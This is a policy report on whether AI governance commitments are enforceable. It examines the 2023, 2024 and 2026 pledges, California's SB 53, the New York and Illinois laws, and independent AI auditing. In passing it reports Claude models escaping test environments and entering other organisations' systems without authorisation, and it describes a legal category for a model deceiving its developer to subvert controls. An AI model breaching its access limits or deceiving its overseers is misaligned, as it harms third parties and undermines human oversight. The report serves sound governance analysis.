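# Whether transparency and human oversight make AI governance commitments enforceable

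## What it takes for an AI commitment to be enforceable

AI governance commitments are promises by companies and governments about how they will build or use artificial intelligence. They may be voluntary pledges, contract clauses or legal duties. Some address safety risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computers on its own. Others concern rights, such as the right to a fair decision when a public agency uses software to determine who gets a payment. Since 2023, governments have repeatedly asked frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to sign such commitments, and critics have kept asking what would happen to a company that broke one.

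A typical safety commitment is a developer's promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Seven US companies promised this to the Biden administration in July 2023. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text of their pledges, commits them to internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find out how it could fail or be misused. A typical rights commitment is a welfare agency's promise that a machine will not refuse anyone a benefit unless a caseworker has looked at the file. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a similar right, with exceptions. The developer and the agency are both operators, meaning that each runs an AI system and answers for its use.

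An operator may keep either promise for its own reasons. Enforcement matters when the operator has a strong reason to break the promise, such as a rival about to release a better model or an agency backlog of ten thousand claims. Enforcing a commitment means that a body with authority over the operator makes it comply or face a consequence for not complying.

### The five links

Enforcing an AI commitment depends on a duty, a record, a checker, an authority and a consequence. A gap in any one of these usually lets an unwilling operator avoid complying.

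The duty has to be specific enough to breach. A developer can hardly break a promise to test its models "responsibly", but if it promises to finish a named set of biological and hacking tests before any customer gets access, it breaks its word by skipping one. The duty also has to cover the right models. The 2023 pledges applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not require a company to test a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O’Brien, judged the pledges significant and their explicit focus on the frontier notable, but found that they raised a number of questions. In the welfare case, the word "alone" is hard to apply. If a caseworker clicks "confirm" on two hundred refusals an hour, it is not obvious whether a machine alone has refused them.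 An agency that wants to be held to its promise has to spell out what the caseworker must do, such as open the file and write down a reason.

The record must be able to reveal a breach. For a model, this means dated test results and usually a system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests and safeguards. For the welfare agency, it means a log of who opened each file, for how long, and how often caseworkers overturned the machine's recommendation. Many records do not meet this standard. For example, a system card that covers only the tests the company chose to run will not reveal that it left one out.

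Someone independent then has to verify the record by checking its claims against evidence that the party making them does not control. A reader can check a system card for internal consistency, but needs access to the model, the raw results or the people who ran the tests to learn whether the card is true. Similarly, a claimant who gets a refusal letter signed by a caseworker can't tell from the signature whether the caseworker read the file.

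Finding a breach also doesn't give the finder the power to correct it. A researcher who proves that a company skipped a test can publish the proof but can't order the company to withdraw the model. Only a body with authority over the operator can do that: a regulator, a court, a ministry overseeing the agency that operates the model, or a customer whose contract grants that power.

Finally, the consequence of breaking a commitment has to matter to the operator. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $1 million fine would matter little to a company of that size, but an order to withdraw a model might change its plans. Taxpayers ultimately pay a public agency's fines, so its managers may care more about a court ruling that voids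 the agency's decisions.

Accountability is the usual word for the checker, the authority and the consequence together. An accountable operator must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence.

### What transparency and human oversight supply

Transparency means making information about a system, or about an operator's conduct, available to outsiders. It supplies only one of the five links, the record. Publishing a document does not make a vague duty more precise, and it gives readers neither access to the evidence behind the document nor power over its author. Legislators can add the missing links. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, makes large developers answerable for following their own published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test models and what they will do at each level of risk. Those commitments are enforceable because of the statute and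 the state official who can sue under it.

Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor an AI system, understand its output, and change or stop it. A caseworker who reads a file and reverses a wrongful refusal helps one claimant before the harm occurs, without a regulator acting or anyone publishing anything. But the caseworker works for the agency and cannot discipline it, and outsiders learn nothing from the reversal alone about the thousands of other files. A promise of human oversight is therefore also a commitment that needs the five links. Someone has to define what the reviewer must do, log the reviews, check the log, and have the power to act when the review turns out to be a formality.

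In institutional oversight, a body outside the individual decision, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or a regulator that licenses the software, reviews whether and how an operator may use a system at all. This differs from human oversight of individual decisions, in which a caseworker can overturn a refusal, because the outside body can tell the agency to switch the system off.

### Recent pledges

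In the 2023 White House pledges, AI companies promised red-teaming and public reports on what each new model could and could not do. The companies intended the pledges to remain in effect until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Some of the pledges called for third-party oversight, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that they lacked details about who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

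At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries went further in one respect, by making commitments specific enough to breach, including one with a deadline. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds at which they would become intolerable, although each company set its own thresholds. Researchers have since scored companies on the 2023 and 2024 pledges and found uneven compliance.

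The most detailed of the recent pledges about internal controls is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The sixth company was Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported. Basu therefore correctly names xAI as the sixth company, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external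 auditor* correctly names SpaceX.

The text runs to a single page plus signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
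- an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and sees that the company remedies what they find.

The wording on hacking was prompted by recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They said it might make sense to write the four layers into law over time, but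 that they would carry them out either way.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

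King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks, drafted the ten principles after a meeting of AI leaders at the king's Scottish estate. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) that the foundation did not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation. It is also unclear who has signed them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC as saying that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed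 With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, found no list of signatories. This may not matter much for a statement of values, but a duty cannot be enforced unless it is clear who holds it.

| Pledge | Duty | Record | Checker | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Test models beyond the 2023 frontier | Public reports on new models | Outside testers; no auditor named | None named | None stated |
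| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a framework by February 2025; stop if risk exceeds the company's own thresholds | The published framework | Left to each company | None named | None stated |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Set up four layers of control | Reports to a board committee | Auditor or evaluator that the company hires | None named in the text | None stated; "morally binding" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts on serious incidents | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | None reported | None reported |
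| Dumfries House, December 2026 | General principles only | None reported | None reported | None | None |

The last two columns are empty in every row. The earlier columns show some progress, mostly in the Joint Commitment. Under it, an outside auditor examines a company's controls, whereas the 2023 pledges offered outside testing of its models. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The Joint Commitment therefore gives the public less of a record than the Seoul signatories promised.

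### The argument over the Joint Commitment

Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced an enforcement mechanism when the companies signed, and the page states no consequence for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". He also talked of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, and of naming someone to oversee the agreement. In December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, which agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadline makes the hiring duty easier to check, since each company should have an auditor by 1 January. But the companies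 are due to choose their auditors before the control standards are due, and the auditors will presumably judge them against those standards.

Part of the case for the accord is that the realistic alternative in September was probably no federal commitment at all, since Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation and Trump opposes new federal rules. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei also called it a start and said that how to address the technology's "very real risks" was still under discussion. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as balancing regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called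 the framework "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argues that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect these problems. That would give the accord an enforcing authority and a penalty, though its text mentions neither. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done, as The News International reported in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The reply seems right about the duties the companies signed. A hacking statute may apply to a company whose model breaks into a hospital's systems, but it gives prosecutors no grounds to act against a company that merely failed to appoint an auditor. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with bad actors, but Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.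 The FTC pursues companies for deceiving consumers, so it is the agency most likely to treat a broken public promise as an offence in itself.

Other critics disagreed about what to fix. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks will grow as models improve. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the meeting as a sign that the government was listening to public concern but still believed that regulation inhibits innovation.

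### Four positions

These disputes reflect four broader views of how to make AI commitments enforceable. Some people argue that publication makes commitments binding, because once an operator has published its promise and a record of its conduct, regulators, courts, investors and its own staff can hold it to them. Others think that disclosure needs an independent auditor, since the operator writes the record and outsiders cannot tell whether it is true. For decisions about individuals, many lawmakers and rights advocates hold that a human overseer protects people, because someone who understands the case can stop a machine's mistake before it does harm. Their opponents hold that human oversight gives false assurance because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They say this bias leads reviewers to approve errors while their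 presence makes the system look safe.

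## The case that publishing a commitment makes it binding

A frontier developer knows more about its models than any regulator does. A policy known as "trust but verify" therefore lets developers write their own safety rules, requires them to publish the rules, and holds them to the published text.

California was the first state to put this into law, with SB 53. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked three scholars to help the state find a workable approach. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, annual outside audits, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The scholars' group backed no particular bill, but legislators drew on its principles when they wrote SB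 53 the following year.

### Why let companies write the rules

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that developers have the most complete information about what their models can do and what could go wrong. An outside agency writing test procedures would have less information, and the models might change before the procedures took effect. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, call this an evidence dilemma, in which premature rules may entrench the wrong policy and late ones leave the public exposed. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma because lawmakers can learn from companies' disclosures before legislating again. These writers know the system from the inside, but some have a stake in it. One now works for the California agency that receives companies' incident reports, and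 another, who also co-led the California report, has joined Anthropic.

When a company keeps its safety rules internal, managers can waive them just before a launch without anyone outside knowing. Once the rules are public, an employee, a rival or a state attorney can compare them with what the company does. Because the company wrote the rules itself, it can hardly argue in court that a regulator misunderstood the technology or asked for the impossible. A self-written rule is therefore easier to enforce than an imposed one, provided that it is precise.

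Much of the historical case in the California report concerns companies that knew about a danger and hid it. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single mild line. The industry settled with the states only in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. If the law had forced these firms to publish what they knew, regulators could have acted much sooner. Bommasani and colleagues think honest firms would gain too, since a company with public, independently verified safety practices faces less risk from lawsuits.

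These cases are better evidence that concealment does harm than that publication makes a commitment binding. Doctors had published strong evidence on lung cancer by the 1950s, and the cigarette companies weakened its effect anyway. The report's success stories also rely on means other than publication, since none of them left the manufacturer to write the standard. California's building code caps the height of a stair at 7.5 inches, government agencies evaluate the safety of pesticides, and the federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency, though a foundation for accountability, is often insufficient without independent verification.

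### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which had combined revenues with their affiliates of more than $500 million in the previous year.

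The act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring tools and chatbots that give thousands of people bad medical advice.

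SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model could cross one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company describes its own approach to each subject, and the law sets no capability threshold and prescribes no test. The words "comply with" make whatever the company has written a statutory duty.

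The company must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement. The company must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

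SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban gives the state a second way to pursue a broken commitment. A company that skips a promised test for bioweapons risk has broken its framework, and if its system card implies that the test took place, it has also made a false statement.

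Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore usually learn that something is missing, and investigators can request the original.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow and covers four kinds. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its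 own developer to subvert its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Intrusions into other organisations' systems like those Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would not obviously qualify. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them, although the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

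SB 53 also lets a developer choose which incident-reporting standards it follows. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least as strict as SB 53's, and the developer may declare that it will follow that document instead. If it then fails to do so, it violates SB 53, even if the document is only guidance.

A large developer that breaks these rules, including its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the act, but the penalty clause does not cover them. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model with a computing cost of $200 million could have brought a penalty of $20 million. The penalty clause also gives courts no power to stop a release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor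 Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reported that Anthropic wants California to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed laws built around the same elements, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act was originally more demanding. As the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains, the version the legislature passed required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, a court could have judged the precautions themselves, not only whether the company followed its own rules.

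The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes New York's amended act as closer to California's, although it pairs incident reporting with an oversight office. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the signing in December 2025. New York does not require an outside audit. The legislature had originally approved an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

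Illinois does require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Until 2028, then, no American state will require an independent check of whether a developer has followed its framework.

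### Older laws that bind a company to its statements

A company that publishes a safety promise also exposes itself to laws that long predate modern AI. The FTC can act on a broken public promise if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, and much of American privacy enforcement relies on this power. In 2011 the FTC charged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook agreed to an FTC order to settle the charges, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. The delay was typical because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind until the company breaks an order.

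State deception law can cover statements made outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions at its suppliers' factories was commercial speech, so an activist could sue over it under the state's consumer laws. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the statements were false. California voters later limited such private suits to people who had lost money or property. That would exclude most people who worry about an AI company's safety promises but have not bought anything from it.

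Akerman, a law firm, likens the Illinois act to securities law because both require disclosure and leave the public to judge it. A company about to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, the S-1, and is liable to buyers for a material misstatement in it, even an innocent one. In its amended S-1 of November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. If the company had said this only in a blog post, few readers would have had a legal claim if the statement were misleading. However, an expectation is harder to prove false than a fact, and investors can recover only what they lost on the shares, so they have nothing to recover if breaking a safety promise makes the company more valuable.

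Customers can get stronger rights by contract. A hospital that buys access to a model can write the developer's safety framework into the agreement, and then leave or claim damages if the developer breaks it. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* predicts that transparency disclosures will become standard in business AI agreements, and advises buyers to use the published reports when they vet suppliers. The federal government has extra leverage as a customer, because a contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can owe it triple damages under the False Claims Act. But federal contracts can also weaken a commitment, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

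### Whether disclosure changes conduct

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence on whether publication changes what companies do comes from other industries.

The most famous example is now in doubt. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades, based on hygiene inspections, for restaurants to display at the door. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared the county with the rest of California and found that grading cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined that finding with fuller data on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall anyway, and they found the same apparent effect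 in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

Reports on tap water provide better evidence. Under a 1996 law, American water suppliers have to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, and the larger ones have to mail it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail reports cut their total violations by 30% to 44% as a result, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Since households can rarely switch water supplier, the pressure presumably came from complaints, local politics or the managers' own embarrassment.

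Even moving published information to a more prominent place can matter. A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with those of other owners and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%.

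The Toxics Release Inventory, like SB 53, relies on companies to report on themselves. American factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than their industry peers did. But *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the reported reductions did not always show up in the air. The pattern of digits in the lead and nitric acid figures also suggested that some firms were not reporting accurately.

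In the water and mining cases, where the results were strongest, the government decided what counted as a violation, and the figures reached people who could put pressure on the company. An SB 53 transparency report lacks most of this. Each developer picks its own tests and thresholds, then summarises the results in prose that is hard to compare with a rival's. The studies give good reason to expect that publishing standard measurements would improve AI companies' conduct, but much less reason to expect the same from publishing rules that each company wrote for itself.

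### Vaguer promises

Once breaking a promise costs money, a company's lawyers have a reason to change "will" to "may". SB 53 does little to stop them, because it lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't say how precise it must be. Ziosi and colleagues include the right amount of detail among the design choices California faces. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can also escape an awkward promise by publishing an updated policy. The 30-day rule seems to allow a developer to drop a test, release the model and explain the change afterwards.

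Other laws also give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's code of ethics. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that the code was aspirational and so could not have misled them.

A defender of "trust but verify" can reply that publication at least lets readers see which commitments are vague. If one company names its tests while another promises "appropriate" ones, a cautious bank can buy from the first. Each published justification for weakening a framework also gives legislators a reason to tighten the law. This reply works best for risks that customers bear themselves. A firm that buys a coding assistant gains little from the seller's precautions against bioweapons, so it has little reason to pay for a stricter promise.

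Minimum standards written into law would address this more directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce such standards. California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to conduct an annual review, but it covers only the definitions of which models and companies fall under the act. To set minimum standards, the state would also have to acquire some of the expertise that "trust but verify" leaves to the developers.

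### Trade secrets and free speech

The requirement to publish may not survive in court. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

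AB 2013 lists 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the arguments of xAI and California. xAI says that the state is compelling it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, that the law is too vague, and that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California replies that these are high-level facts about a product that help people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting greater transparency.

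*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a First Amendment challenge to such a law may depend on which of three tests the courts apply. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, allows the state to compel purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

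On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. But he said it was too early to decide whether the law requires more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

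Some legal experts fear that a broad ruling could bring down other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risks are probably more vulnerable than its safety frameworks, although the summaries would tell outsiders more about a particular model. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on topics such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing moderation policies. It also blocked a law that required online businesses to give opinions on the risks they posed to children. A published safety framework resembles an existing policy, whereas a risk summary looks more like an opinion on a disputed danger. The trade-secret objection is weaker against SB 53 because companies may redact their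 secrets.

Even if California lost, customers and investors could still sue a company over false statements it chose to make. But a company could then choose to publish very little. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

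## The case that disclosure needs an independent auditor

A developer could publish far more than SB 53 requires and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether its safety claims are true. Suppose it reports that a new model scored well below its threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon. Readers cannot tell how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test, or whether the version tested is the one customers now use. Every sentence in the report may be accurate, but the company chose the test, the threshold and which results to publish, so readers are relying on its judgement as well as its honesty.

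Advocates of independent auditing think that a safety claim should count only once someone with access to the evidence, and no stake in the result, has checked it. Publishing all the evidence would often be unwise. The full record of a bioweapons test could help someone build the weapon, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many such details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can study them in private and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts.

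### From verifiable claims to audits

Much of this argument goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and dozens of co-authors. AI companies were then publishing ethical principles that outsiders could not hold them to. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time, and his co-authors wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that people could test against evidence and might find to be false. For example, people could test the claim "Our system's error rate for women is within two percentage points of its rate for men on this set of cases," but "We take fairness seriously" is too vague to test. The paper proposed ten ways to support verifiable claims, including rewards for people who find safety flaws, better logs of how developers built a system, and third-party audits. For audits, it recommended only that a task force study how to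 conduct and fund them.

Brundage now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* is much more ambitious. It proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims and also judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its security and decision-making. This would include models that only its staff use, because a model can do harm before customers have access to it. Each finding would state the assumptions behind it and lapse when they stopped being true, which could happen within days if the company updated the model. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in demand for audits.

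### What each kind of access can confirm

A developer might claim that it tested a model for bioweapons risk before release and that the model stayed below the threshold. From the public documents, readers can tell whether the figures contradict each other or whether a test promised in the safety framework is missing. But Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products, and that such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

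A tester who can use the model learns more. If a company claims that its safeguards block all help with a certain pathogen, one successful request disproves it. Confirming the claim is much harder, since two weeks of failed attempts don't show that a third week would fail too. The tester also can't learn from the model whether the company finished its own tests before the launch date, or what a more capable internal model can do.

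An auditor can use internal records and staff interviews to answer those questions. They can compare the dates on the raw results with the release date, look for test runs the company left out of its report, and ask an engineer why someone raised the threshold the week before launch. But the company usually selects the files, and an auditor may not know what else to ask for. Full access also cannot establish that a test measures the right thing. A model might fail every question in a biology exam and still greatly help someone working in a laboratory.

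Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The first matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so anyone reading an AI audit today still has to trust that the company did not deceive the auditor.

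### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still write what the client wants to hear. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, which has required many polluting factories to submit environmental audits since 1996. Each factory traditionally hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported on a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories.

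About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians revisited a random sample of these factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories in the new system also cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations,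 and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

The Gujarat experiment isolates the effect of who picks and pays the auditor as well as any comparable experiment, although its results reflect the whole package of changes, including the repeat measurements. Two features of Gujarat would be hard to reproduce in AI. A technician can settle a dispute about a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, whereas experts disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to escape control. The regulator could also close a factory, so an honest report had consequences.

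The Joint Commitment and the Illinois act both leave the developer to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

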